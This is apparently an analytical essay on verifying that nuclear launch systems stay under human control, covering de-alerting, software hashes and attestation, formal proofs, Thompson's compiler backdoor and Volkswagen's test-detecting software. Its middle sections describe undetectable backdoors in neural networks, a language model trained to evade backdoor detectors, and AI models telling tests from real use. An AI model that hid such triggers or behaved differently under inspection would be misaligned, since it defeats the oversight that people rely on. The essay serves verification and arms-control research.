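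Removing warheads is a form of *de-alerting*, taking physical steps to lengthen the time between an order and a launch. Blair wanted such steps because Russia had nearly 2,000 strategic warheads ready to fire on warning. Its procedures allowed fifteen minutes for a response, including only three or four for leaders to decide. In January 1995, a Norwegian scientific rocket had set off an alert that reached Yeltsin. Later in 1997, Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel argued in *Scientific American* that the United States and Russia should take missiles off alert by physical means.

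The United States had already done this to some of its own missiles. As part of the 1991 initiatives, technicians went to the silos of 450 Minuteman II missiles, which were due for retirement, and locked a safety switch in each one that kept the motors from igniting. Launch crews could not override the switch from their control centres, so a team would have had to return to each silo to unlock it.

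Rivals could verify some of these steps with methods they have used before. Inspectors have counted warheads under soft covers, and they could use the same method to confirm that a missile carries none. A military would need trucks, cranes and crews at many silos to put warheads back on a large force, and satellites would have days or weeks to detect them. Unlocking a switch is quicker and easier to hide, so inspectors would have to seal the switch and return often.

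Removing the warheads would also guarantee human control more firmly than any rule about software. A computer could not start a nuclear attack with a missile whose warhead was in a storage bunker, because people would first have to fetch the warhead and install it.

De-alerting also has serious drawbacks. An attacker could destroy many warheads at once if they were stored together in a few bunkers. In a crisis, each side might rush to reload before the other, and the rush could look like preparation for an attack. Inspectors also cannot visit a submarine on patrol without revealing where it is. *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025) describes a similar trade-off in disarmament, where the steps that are hardest to reverse also require the most intrusive inspections and cost the most. It adds that no step is truly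 irreversible for a state willing to accept the burden of reversing it. De-alerting could therefore give other governments more time to respond, but it could not guarantee that a state would keep its weapons off alert permanently.

### How the promises compare

| Promise | What outsiders could see | Reversal time | Was it kept? | How others found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese no first use, since 1964 | Size and readiness of the forces | None for the decision; longer if warheads are stored apart | No first use so far; war plans unknown | They have only China's statements and observation of its forces |
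| Soviet ban on biological weapons, from 1972 | Almost nothing until the 1979 leak | None: the programme never stopped | No | A defector in 1989, then Yeltsin's admission |
| Soviet no first use, 1982 to 1993 | Some exercises | None | No first use, but doctrine favoured pre-emption | East German files and CIA analysis |
| Tactical weapons, 1991–92 | Withdrawals from ships and foreign bases, but not destruction | Days or weeks for stored weapons; much longer for dismantled ones | Largely by the United States; uncertain for Russia | National statements and intelligence |
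| Detargeting, 1994 | Nothing | Seconds to minutes | Both said yes; nobody could check | Officials' statements and Blair's research |
| Verified de-alerting (proposed) | Missiles without warheads, seals, vehicles | Minutes or hours for a switch; days or weeks for many warheads | Rivals have never tried it | Inspectors and satellites would tell them |
| Human control, as states now promise it | Almost nothing | Possibly minutes, if replacement software is ready | Unknown | Probably a leak, a defector or an accident |

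The 1991 initiatives are evidence against the sceptic's fifth premise, that a pledge nobody can check is worth little. They had no verification system, yet thousands of weapons were removed from ships and forward bases. The biological weapons case supports the premise. One difference is that removing weapons from a ship is easier to observe than research inside a laboratory, but that may not be why the initiatives worked. Bush and Gorbachev both wanted tighter control of these weapons while the Soviet Union was breaking up. Perhaps governments agree to visible changes mainly when they already intend to make them. Even then, a rival could learn something from such a change, because a government that planned to cheat would be less willing to make it.

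These are also only the cases that became known. Scholars know about Soviet planning and Biopreparat because the Soviet bloc collapsed and insiders talked. They have no comparable access to Chinese war plans, so the absence of known Chinese violations is weaker evidence of compliance than it appears.

Whether the first and third premises hold depends largely on how a state keeps people in control. Like detargeting, a software setting is invisible to outsiders and can be undone with one command. A state would have to alter equipment to bypass a switch that only a person can close, and inspectors could look for those alterations at the sites they visited.

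## Why software is hard to verify

A launch console with a physical key usually contains software that reads the key's position and passes on the result, so inspectors who had tested the key would still have to examine the program. They would need to know whether the program they are shown is the one that runs, and whether it does anything besides what its owner claims. If it contains a neural network, they would need a way to predict what it will do. They would also have to rule out other routes to a launch and judge how long their findings would hold after they left, because a gap on any one of these points could let the state break its pledge.

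### Is this the program that runs?

Programmers write *source code*, which other programmers can read. A processor cannot run it directly, so a program called a *compiler* translates it into *machine code*, a long series of numbers that people can read only with great effort. Inspectors who read the source code learn something about the console only if the console is running machine code compiled from that source.

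Inspectors could check what the console is running by using a *hash*, a short number computed from a file. If any part of the file changes, so does the hash. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a hash of 256 binary digits. Changing one letter of the file typically changes about half of them, and nobody is known to have found two different files with the same hash. Inspectors could record the hash of a program they had reviewed and, on later visits, compare it with the hash of the program on every console.

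The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) requires program offices to install only certified software, and suggests comparing the certified and installed versions bit by bit. It also counts configuration and data files as software, which matters because one line in a settings file can switch off a check that the program still contains.

A hash identifies a file but does not show what the file does. It is also only as trustworthy as the computer that calculates it. A console running forbidden software could keep the approved file in storage and return that file's hash whenever inspectors asked for it.

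The link between source code and machine code is harder to establish. Ken Thompson, who helped to create the Unix operating system, explained why in a lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). His trick had three steps:

1. He altered the compiler so that whenever it translated Unix's login program, it added a second password that he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed this.
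2. He added another alteration, which took effect when the compiler translated a new version of itself and put both alterations into the result.
3. He compiled this version once, installed it as the official compiler and deleted both alterations from the source code.

After that, the source code of both the compiler and the login program was clean. But each new compiler still carried the alterations, because the old one had compiled it, and each new login program accepted Thompson's password. He concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. He had first read about the idea in an Air Force critique of another system's security. In a launch console, the equivalent of his password would be a second launch code that appears nowhere in the source.

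The Air Force tells its developers to buy compilers "blind", so that the seller does not know they are for nuclear weapons. This is a sensible defence against outsiders, but it does not help foreign inspectors, because the state they are inspecting chose the compiler and may have altered it.

### Does it do only what its owner claims?

According to the Nautilus Institute, the United States simulates the electronic launch of Minuteman missiles twice a year, although the performance data are classified. These tests are mainly useful for showing that a missile responds to a valid order, whereas a pledge of human control depends on the system doing nothing when no person has given an order.

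Testing is much weaker for software, because a program may take a forbidden action only in rare circumstances. Nobody can check every combination of states that nuclear software could produce, according to an article in War on the Rocks. Even a program with one kilobyte of working memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits.

Testers therefore have to sample. If a fault appears in a fraction p of situations, the chance of missing it in n random tests is (1 − p)^n. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 3/p tests, or about three million for a fault that appears once in a million situations. Andrew Fishberg, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applies this to self-driving cars in his chapter of *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025). Human drivers have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of dying per hour of driving. Showing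 by tests that a car is a thousand times safer would take a billion hours of driving, or more than 110,000 years.

These figures are for accidental faults. A programmer who wanted to hide a launch function could make it respond only to one secret 64-bit number. Inspectors who tried a million numbers a second would need more than half a million years to try them all.

*Formal verification* replaces sampling with mathematical proof. Engineers write a model of the system and a requirement, such as "the launch signal is never on unless the key switch is closed", and prove that the requirement holds in every state the model can reach. In 2009 Australian researchers completed such a proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. The work took roughly 20 person-years. The proof assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly, so it would not have caught Thompson's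 trick.

Fishberg compares this to designing a bridge, where the calculations are only as good as the figures for the steel and the list of loads. The model of a launch program would probably end at the wire from the key switch. If a technician replaced the switch with an electric relay, the proof would still be correct even though the console no longer needed a person to turn the key.

What a proof shows also depends on which requirement the state chooses. The Department of the Air Force requires two separate human confirmations before software sends the final signal to launch a missile or release a bomb. But the software may send that signal automatically if people have already taken certain earlier steps, such as prearming the weapon and entering its authorisation code. Another government might require a human act at the last moment. Both could prove that their software requires human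 action, but at different points before the weapon is used.

Sceptics sometimes cite Rice's theorem, published in 1953, to argue that no such check can work. The theorem rules out any procedure that correctly decides, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose inspectors had a procedure that could tell whether any given program would ever send a launch signal without a key. They could take any calculation and write a program that runs it and, if it finishes, sends the signal without a key. Applying the procedure to that program would reveal whether the calculation ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every calculation, so the inspectors' procedure cannot exist.

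Under the theorem, engineers can still prove something about a particular program, especially one they wrote with the proof in mind. Inspectors could refuse to approve any program that came without a proof they could check.

### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software kept emissions within legal limits only during official tests. In those tests, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software tracked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched a test, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road, it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that some 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

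Regulators had approved these cars for years before engineers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure their exhaust on ordinary roads. The engineers were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, an environmental research group. In May 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times. A BMW tested the same way was mostly within the limit, so faulty instruments were an unlikely explanation. Volkswagen offered a recall that December, but the repaired cars still failed California's tests. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models.

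Software in a launch console could detect an inspection just as easily, because the hosts would know the date in advance and would disconnect the missile before anyone touched the controls. Recent AI models can also sometimes distinguish a test from real use.

The engineers caught Volkswagen by driving the cars where the company did not control the conditions. Inspectors cannot do this with a launch system, because its real use is a nuclear attack. The regulators could also keep Volkswagen's new models off the market, whereas nobody can withhold approval from another country's missiles. But the function that recognised the test was in the engine software, and computer scientists later found it by analysing that software. Inspectors who could read the code would have had a better chance of catching Volkswagen than those who only ran the official test.

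### Can inspectors read a neural network?

A neural network consists of numbers called *weights*, often millions or billions of them, rather than a list of instructions that someone could read. The computer combines these weights with the input in one layer of arithmetic after another. A training program, not the developers, sets the weights by adjusting them until the network gives the right answers for a large set of examples.

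A state might use a neural network in its launch equipment to confirm that an officer is present by recognising their face or voice. Inspectors with a copy of all the network's weights would have a complete description of it, but they might still be unable to tell whether some image would pass the check with no officer in the room.

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out what each part of a neural network does. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, judge that these methods cannot yet provide evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive. They argue that arms control has no measurement for AI comparable to the neutron measurements that let INF Treaty inspectors tell an SS-20 missile from an SS-25.

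Existing tools also do worse against someone who expects them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares methods for finding a *backdoor*, a hidden response that a particular input triggers. The four detectors that examined a language model's internal activity all performed worse on a model whose developers had trained it to evade such detection, although its visible behaviour was still perfect.

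Better tools may not solve the problem entirely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical method. Their simpler construction works for any network that sorts inputs into categories. The trainer adds a component that changes the network's answer when tiny details of the input form a valid digital signature, the kind of code that proves who sent an electronic message. In the example of the officer, someone with the secret key could slightly alter any image so that it passed as his face. Inspectors without the key could not use testing to find even one input on which the altered network and the original give different answers.

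That proof assumes that digital signatures are secure and that inspectors can only submit inputs and look at the answers. A second construction hides the backdoor even from inspectors who have all the weights and the training data. Some training methods begin by drawing random numbers, and the dishonest trainer substitutes numbers that look random but contain a pattern. To detect the pattern, inspectors would have to solve certain mathematical problems, and the second proof assumes, as cryptographers believe, that no computer can solve them in a reasonable time.

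The second construction covers only two types of simple network. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that both have a single hidden layer, and that in one of them an outsider could find equally powerful trick inputs without the key. Their own construction works for certain deep networks whose first layer compresses the input with fixed random numbers, and it lets the trainer alter an input greatly while the output hardly changes. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, the tampered and honest networks differ statistically by roughly √(m/n), while the trainer's advantage over everyone else grows exponentially with n/m. When the compression is strong, even an inspector with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell the two apart. Honest networks of this type also have pairs of very different inputs that give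 nearly the same output, but the dishonest trainer knows how to find them, and inspectors could learn little about that knowledge from the weights.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through false labels in its training data. Such an attacker cannot hide the rule that triggers the backdoor from a defender who has the model and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used. This result helps a state that fears sabotage by a data supplier, but it does not help foreign inspectors, because the inspected state also controls the weights and the random numbers and is unlikely to give them examples of its own trigger.

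These papers mean that inspectors could not treat a fruitless search as proof that a network has no backdoor, though none of them shows that any military network contains one. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a buyer could supply the random numbers and check the training, but a nuclear-armed state would be unlikely to let a rival do this. Keeping neural networks out of launch equipment would be simpler, because it is much easier to establish that a small program contains no network than to establish what a network will do.

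### Is there another route to launch?

Inspectors could be satisfied with a console and still miss an undeclared route to the missile. Nuclear command systems have spare routes by design, because an order must get through even after an attack. The United States can launch Minuteman missiles from an aircraft if it loses the underground control centres, and according to the Nautilus Institute it tests this each year by launching a missile. Perimetr's command rockets gave the Soviet Union a spare route too. A second route is therefore not evidence of cheating by itself, and inspectors would have to find out whether each route requires a person.

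Inspectors could start with the person who gives the launch order and follow the order towards the missile. This would show that the declared route needs a human, but it would not reveal any other routes. They could instead start at the missile, since every route has to end at the circuit that ignites its motor. If the host let them trace each wire and antenna connected to that circuit, they would have a good chance of finding an undeclared route. But they would not know from the missile's end who or what had sent the signal.

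The codes in a launch order prove only that the sender had them, so a computer that held the codes could send the same characters as a president's staff. The crew would check the message, find it valid and turn their keys in good faith. That would satisfy paragraph 1(b) of the sample clause set out earlier, which requires an act by the crew. But nobody would have given the order that paragraph 1(a) requires, and neither the crew nor an inspector beside them could tell.

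To verify its own systems, the Department of the Air Force traces what it calls critical signals, the actions and messages that ready a weapon for use. Each trace must run from a human act to the weapon and list every component in between. Engineers can do this because they have the complete drawings, which a foreign inspector would not have.

The starting point of even a complete trace depends on which step counts as the human act. The Air Force does not require nuclear safety certification for the software that plans aircraft missions, because a person enters the targeting data into the weapon system. If an AI program chose the target and an officer typed it in, the trace would begin with the officer's typing.

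### Will it be the same tomorrow?

Military software has to change as engineers correct faults, close security holes and replace parts that manufacturers no longer make. A hash would show inspectors that the software had changed, but not whether the change mattered. Correcting a misspelt warning on the screen would alter the hash as completely as removing the check on the key, so inspectors would have to study every new version.

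Changing the software can also invalidate earlier tests. Fishberg notes that after any modification to a self-driving car, the billion hours of test driving must start again. Proofs are easier to update, because engineers who replace one sensor need only show that the new one meets the assumptions in the original proof.

The Air Force saves effort by reviewing updates less strictly when it considers them less important. In the strictest reviews, a separate organisation uses its own tools to look for sabotage. Developers can test an update themselves if it doesn't change the nuclear code and the safety office thinks it is unlikely to affect nuclear functions. This is reasonable for a government that trusts its own engineers, but foreign inspectors would have to trust them too. In 2022 the Air Force also added rules for *continuous delivery*, which means releasing small updates often. Inspectors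 who visited a few times a year would fall behind such frequent updates.

A state that meant to cheat could secretly prepare a second version of the program and install it after the inspectors left, without waiting for a routine update. If the consoles accept new software over a network, as the Russian missiles Blair described accepted new targets, the change might take seconds. If technicians have to replace a sealed chip at each console, it would take much longer and damage the seals.

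### What an inspection would show an attacker

Searching a program for a hidden launch function takes much the same work as searching it for a weakness to exploit. The attacker's task is easier, because an attacker needs to find only one mistake, while inspectors need to be confident that the whole program contains no forbidden function. If inspectors found a mistake and said nothing, the host would never know, and the flaw might then be exploitable at every launch centre that uses the program.

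A code review could reveal a flaw that an adversary might use to block a launch order and weaken the state's ability to retaliate. In the worst case, the adversary might send an order itself, so an inspection meant to keep people in control could help someone else take control from them. A state that intends to keep its pledge therefore has a good reason to refuse a code review. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge this objection and propose that governments agree in advance which components, such as code, weights and logs, they will open to inspection. This would limit the exposure, but the parts of the code that matter most for the pledge are also among the most useful to an attacker.

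### Launch code and warning software

Most of these problems get worse as programs grow and change, but launch-critical code can be small, old and fixed. Until 2019, the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a computer system that carries messages to its nuclear forces. When a program has hardly changed in decades, inspectors can review it once and recognise it later, though its age doesn't make it safe.

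Launch code also has a simple job, and some governments already have reasons to keep it simple. The Department of the Air Force requires components that send critical signals to do nothing else. Software may not rewrite its own instructions or store a directly usable form of the signal that prearms a weapon. It can assemble that signal only after an operator acts. A program that followed these rules might well be smaller than seL4, and a state could prove that it cannot send the signal unless a person acts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests limiting inspections to "verification zones", the parts of a system that AI must not control, so inspectors would not have to examine everything around the program.

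Some launch equipment is more complex. The nuclear-capable F-35A fighter runs on more than eight million lines of code, though only some of them affect its nuclear bombs. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Air Force's Nuclear Design Certification* (2024) found that officials in the F-35 programme had trouble interpreting the rules on how independent the people checking its nuclear software had to be, even though the aircraft and the rules were their own country's. These difficulties are another reason for a first agreement to begin with a single type of missile.

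The sceptic's first premise is therefore only partly right for launch equipment. Satellites could not detect compliance, but inspectors at the console could find good evidence of it in a short program and a switch that cuts the circuit. That evidence would cover only the *declared system*, the equipment the state had shown them. The most serious remaining problem is an undeclared launch path, which better software analysis would not solve.

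The third premise, that a state can change the software inspectors saw as soon as they leave, depends on the equipment's design. It is true of a console that accepts updates over a network, but mostly false of one whose program sits in a sealed chip that technicians have to replace by hand.

For warning and planning software, Fishberg thinks engineers could prove useful properties of networks that process radar or infrared readings, because the inputs are measurable and the requirements are numerical. He does not expect such guarantees for systems that summarise intelligence or recommend a course of action. Nobody has a mathematical definition of a fair summary, and mathematicians have shown that several reasonable definitions of an unbiased classifier usually cannot all hold at once. Even a proof that an infrared network rarely mistakes sunlight for a missile would not show that a person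 had judged the warning. The first premise therefore holds for these systems even if inspectors have full access to the code.

Frequent updates make software hard to verify. Analysts need current data and better models, so it would not be suspicious for a state to replace its warning software every month. Inspectors who spent a year studying one version would end up understanding a program the state no longer used.

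## Technical ways to check that a human is required

Inspectors can avoid some of the difficulty of checking software by examining things that don't depend on it, such as a switch, a cable or a sealed record. An electrician with a meter can tell whether a launch circuit is open, whereas AI, as Fujimoto and Benz point out, has no equivalent of the physical measurements behind earlier treaties. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) think states could ban some military uses of AI if it is clear which uses are banned and other states can verify compliance. The sample clause is fairly clear about what it bans because it names physical acts, but how much of it inspectors could check depends on their method.

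### Inspecting only the parts that matter

Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a report for the Georgetown research centre CSET, argues that inspectors could read much less of a weapon's software than many experts have assumed. Those experts thought inspectors would need to read all of it, since any part they did not see might control the rest. Mittelsteadt wanted to establish whether a system contains AI and, if so, which functions the AI could command. A drone, for example, has separate subsystems for navigation, fuel and firing, and a rule about who decides to fire does not concern the fuel subsystem.

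The owner and the inspectors would divide the system into *verification zones*, which inspectors may examine, and *quarantine zones*, which stay closed. Inspectors assume that every quarantine zone contains AI, then trace each instruction that can reach the firing mechanism. They can confirm that a human controls the weapon if every such instruction comes from a verification zone without AI, but not if any can come from a quarantine zone. This method lets the owner keep the contents of the quarantine zones secret.

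This works only if the closed zones cannot interfere with the open ones. Mittelsteadt suggests separating them with an *air gap*, so that no wire or radio link joins them, or using a checkpoint, a small program that accepts only certain instructions from certain sources. A checkpoint could let a navigation program send coordinates to the weapon but block any command to fire from that program. Inspectors could probably read such a short program, but they would still have to confirm that it was the one running.

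In a launch control centre, the crew's keys and the circuit behind them could form a verification zone. But the order reaches the crew over a communications network that no nuclear-armed state is likely to open to a rival, so under Mittelsteadt's rule inspectors would have to assume that AI might have produced the order. His method could therefore help inspectors check the crew's act, which paragraph 1(b) of the sample clause requires, but not the leader's act under 1(a).

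If a state refused to show any software, inspectors could look for specialised AI chips instead. Mittelsteadt cites a 2019 forecast that chips designed only for AI would make up 70 per cent of those in AI systems within about five years. Inspecting a circuit board reveals few design secrets. But ordinary processors can also run AI, though usually more slowly, so he recommends the method only as a first pass. It is unsuitable for checking the sample clause, which also bans a simple launch timer that needs no AI chip.

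Mittelsteadt also considers how to detect changes made after inspectors leave. Computers give off faint electromagnetic radiation as they run, known as Van Eck radiation, and its pattern depends on the code. A sensor trained on the approved program's patterns could flag any others without access to the code. In work funded by the Pentagon's research agency, a similar sensor detected malware more than 99 per cent of the time.

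That figure does not include false alarms, which could make the sensor useless. Circuits change their emissions as they age, and nearby power lines or radar can distort the reading. The United States has 45 underground launch control centres for its Minuteman missiles. If each had a sensor that gave one false alarm in 10,000 hours, inspectors would have to investigate about 39 a year. Militaries also shield sensitive computers so that spies cannot pick up these emissions, so the sensor would have to sit inside the shield, where the host state would worry about what else it recorded.

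Mittelsteadt calls his report "a list of possibilities, not answers". He expects that most current weapons are too interconnected to divide into zones, and that states would have to build the divisions into new designs. The United States is developing new launch centres for Sentinel, the missile that will replace Minuteman, so it could consider adding these divisions before construction instead of rebuilding old equipment.

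### Switches, codes and one-way cables

Engineers can wire a launch key in two ways. In one design, turning the key sends an input to a program, which controls whether the launch signal is sent. In the other, the power for the launch signal runs through the key switch, so no signal can leave while the switch is open, whatever the program does. Inspectors could test the second design with a meter. With two keys, they could check all four combinations of positions, and current should flow only when both keys are turned.

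The test reveals almost nothing about codes, targets or communications. A state could defeat it by running a wire around the switch or fitting a motor that turns the keys, so inspectors would also have to examine the wiring and the lock. The technology is old and cheap. Its main limit is that a missile may stand kilometres from the crew and respond to a coded signal, so a switch that cuts the power to one transmitter would not stop another that can send the same signal.

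According to the review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Hickey (2024) concludes from the INF Treaty that states should make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. Two governments could apply this to launch consoles by agreeing that the keys must carry the current. Inspectors could then recognise a compliant console without studying its program.

Code locks are another safeguard. Since the 1960s the United States has fitted many of its nuclear weapons with *permissive action links*, which prevent a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Without revealing a real code, a state could show that a training unit rejects wrong ones. But the lock is useful only if the code is secret. Blair, who had served as a Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the unlock codes for those missiles had been eight zeros until 1977, so that nothing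 would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If he was right, an inspector could have confirmed that the missiles had locks without learning who could open them.

States can split a code so that no one person has all of it. Suppose the code is 4821. One officer receives a random number, 7350, and another receives 7471. The numbers add up to 14821, whose last four digits are the code. Neither officer can learn anything about the code from one number alone. This prevents one officer from acting alone, but a computer that stores both numbers can also add them.

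A *one-way data link* lets information leave a network without letting anything back in. A transmitter at one end turns the data into light, and the other end has a light detector but no means of sending light back. A launch centre could use such a link to send maintenance data to an AI program that predicts faults, and the program could not send a command back through it. Industrial plants already use these links, and inspectors could check the hardware by eye. Checking the link would not, however, rule out a second cable or a technician with a memory stick. The Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, reached the control computers of Iran's enrichment plant even though those computers had no internet connection.

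Kimball wants to apply this kind of separation to nuclear command. He thinks AI that helps with early warning should stay "physically disconnected" from launch authority, so that a person is the only connection between the two. He calls such barriers "firebreaks". He also wants to keep AI out of the selection of nuclear targets, but that is much harder to check because a target chosen by software looks the same on paper as one chosen by an officer.

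Some of the firebreaks Kimball envisions would automatically block any step towards nuclear use that lacked human approval. Such a device would have to be able to stop a launch, so a military would fear that a fault or a hacker could make it block a genuine order. A hand-operated switch has this problem too, but it is easier to diagnose and replace when it breaks.

The proposals are at an early stage. The Arms Control Association is working on them with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network, a London-based think tank. According to the network's *Firebreaks* project page, the partners will list specific measures, test them in tabletop exercises for the United States, and then ask experts whether they would suit other nuclear-armed states. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) proposes technical talks among governments on where to place the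 barriers and notes that the nuclear-armed states have not yet agreed on definitions.

### Records that reveal tampering

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, consider it "virtually impossible" to verify that software has no autonomous mode. They propose checking afterwards whether a human ordered a particular attack. Their scheme, designed for drones and other remotely operated weapons, works like this:

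1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands it received and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The operator and the responsible commander each have a physical key containing an identity code.
2. The state keeps the record of the moments up to and including the command to fire. A "glass box", so called because both its hardware and its software are public, stores a hash of that record with the time.
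3. The console sends the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which has separately recorded the time of firing.
4. Inspectors collect the hashes on routine visits. If someone later suspects that a machine chose to attack, they can ask the state for the full record and compare it with the hash.

An altered record would not match its hash. The time on the console must be earlier than the time of firing, because a later command could not have caused the attack. The inspectors hold only hashes and times, so they learn when a weapon fired but not what its operator saw.

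Gubrud and Altmann say that anyone who stole the hashes would get only "gibberish". This is true of video, which contains too much detail to guess, but not of a short file. If the file held a setting with a million possible values, for example, a rival could hash every value in about a second and see which one matched. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the file before hashing it, and to reveal the number only when the file is revealed.

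With that precaution, a state could also deposit a hash of its launch program on the day an agreement took effect and show the program only if a serious dispute arose. It could not then substitute a cleaned-up version, because the hash would not match. But until the state showed the program, nobody else would know whether the hashed version complied with the agreement.

A hash proves that nobody has changed a record since the glass box sealed it, but not that the record was true. A state could feed the box a staged video, and AI has made convincing fakes far easier to make than in 2013. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a command came from a particular person.

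Proof after a nuclear attack would also come too late. Gubrud and Altmann think their measures would be enough for weapons aimed at people and "nonstrategic" targets, but that strategic weapons may need stronger ones. The records could still be useful in peacetime. A glass box at the launch transmitter could count every signal sent during drills and test launches, and inspectors could ask for the crew's record of each one. If the box counted twelve signals and the state could produce only eleven records, the state would have to explain the missing record.

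The scheme Gubrud and Altmann propose in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* also relies on intelligence agencies, which they argue should notice any forbidden activity large enough to threaten another state's security. That is plausible for a fleet of autonomous drones, which a military would have to build and test in large numbers, but an automatic launch device could be just as threatening and fit in a drawer. The cryptography is mature, but Gubrud and Altmann describe the rest of the scheme as a "conceptual sketch".

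### Attestation and jointly built devices

If a console reports the hash of its own program, inspectors have to trust the console. With *attestation*, a separate, protected chip reports the hash instead. When the console starts, the chip computes the hash of each program before that program runs. Inspectors then send a new random number, and the chip signs the number and the hashes with a secret key that never leaves the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The random number prevents the host from reusing a signed response from an earlier visit.

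This shows that a computer containing that chip started with the approved program, but not what the program does, whether someone altered it in memory afterwards, or whether that computer is the one connected to the missile. The host could also have kept a copy of the secret key, which would let it sign whatever answer the inspectors wanted.

Companies already use attestation to protect data on rented computers, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists it as one way to check on AI developers. Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative are cautiously optimistic about such tools, but do not expect industry alone to protect secrets to the standard states demand in arms control.

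A rival would have little reason to trust a chip that the inspected state had made. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider how countries could trust devices that monitor AI chips. The countries could review an existing design or develop a new one together, justifying every choice so that nobody could hide a weakness in it. Countries that trust each other too little for this could each build a processor to the same specification and pass everything through both. If the outputs differed, the device would lock. The processors would sit in nested cases, one built by each side.

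The lock is unacceptable for launch equipment, because a rival could disarm the missiles at the start of a war by having its processor give a different answer and shut down the console. Aarne and Petrie see a similar danger in letting one bloc build the processor that governs another bloc's chips. A jointly built device in a launch centre should therefore only observe and report. Even then, the host would fear that it hid a transmitter or a microphone.

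Taking some of the devices apart would help both sides. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining perhaps one in a thousand, which would give about a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 rigged devices. Launch centres need so few devices that inspectors could examine a much larger share. If two states built 90 devices for 45 centres and inspectors dismantled half of them, chosen at random, they would have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one of five rigged devices. If only one device were rigged, they would have a 50 per cent chance of finding it.

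Aarne and Petrie also discuss whether a state could prove that its drones require a human in the loop, which is similar to proving that a launch console does. They call the idea "quite speculative", partly because nobody knows how to stop a military from swapping the monitored chip for an unrestricted one when war breaks out. In a launch centre, seals could reveal the swap to the next inspectors, but they might not arrive for months.

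### Why counting computing power does not help much

Several researchers want to verify AI agreements by accounting for computing power, which suits large AI projects better than a launch program that could run on one ordinary computer. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six "layers" of verification for such projects:

- security features built into the chips, including attestation
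- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs of use, such as electrical power
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each layer, if complete, could verify compliance by itself, so a state would have to evade several at once. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip features and monitoring devices until engineers have done much more research. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, although their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

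The report deals only with projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. At full speed, 5,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would carry out about 4 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. A program might need only a few thousand operations to send a launch order if sensors detect nuclear explosions and headquarters stays silent for ten minutes. Even if power meters could account for 99 per cent of the computing in a data centre with those chips, the other 1 per cent could run that program about 10^20 times.

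The verification layers that depend on people are also weaker at this scale. Baker and colleagues doubt that whistleblowers and interviews would reliably reveal small AI deployments, because few people need to know about them.

Their division of the problem is more useful. They separate checking that declared activities comply from checking that there are no undeclared ones, and point out that a cheater will choose whichever violation is least likely to be caught. Suppose inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of detecting a rigged console but only a 10 per cent chance of detecting an undeclared launch path. A well-informed cheater would build the path, so the real chance of detection would be 10 per cent, even if the console inspections improved.

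### An inspection of one launch control centre

In a hypothetical case, two states have accepted the sample clause for one type of silo-based missile. The host has declared its launch control centres, let the other side review the launch program and lodged a hash of it. It has also rebuilt the consoles so that the current for the launch transmitter runs through the keys. The inspectors choose one centre, with a day's notice. It resembles an American Minuteman centre. Two officers work underground and are responsible for ten missiles, which four other centres in the squadron can also launch if necessary.

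Those other centres take over while the host disconnects this one and connects its transmitter to test equipment. The host covers screens that are not part of the inspection and uses invented orders with test codes, so the inspectors do not see a real message. The results, if the host appears to comply, might look like this:

| Check | Answer | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the console's serial numbers and seals with the declaration | This is the declared console | The host may have others |
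| Measure the launch circuit in all four combinations of key positions | Current flows only when both keys are turned | Something may bypass the switches or turn the keys |
| Follow the wiring to the transmitter and take apart a spare console chosen by the inspectors | No bypass, timer or extra receiver | The installed console may differ from the spare inside its sealed parts |
| Read the program chip with a jointly built reader and compare the hash | This is the program the inspectors reviewed | The review may have missed a hidden function |
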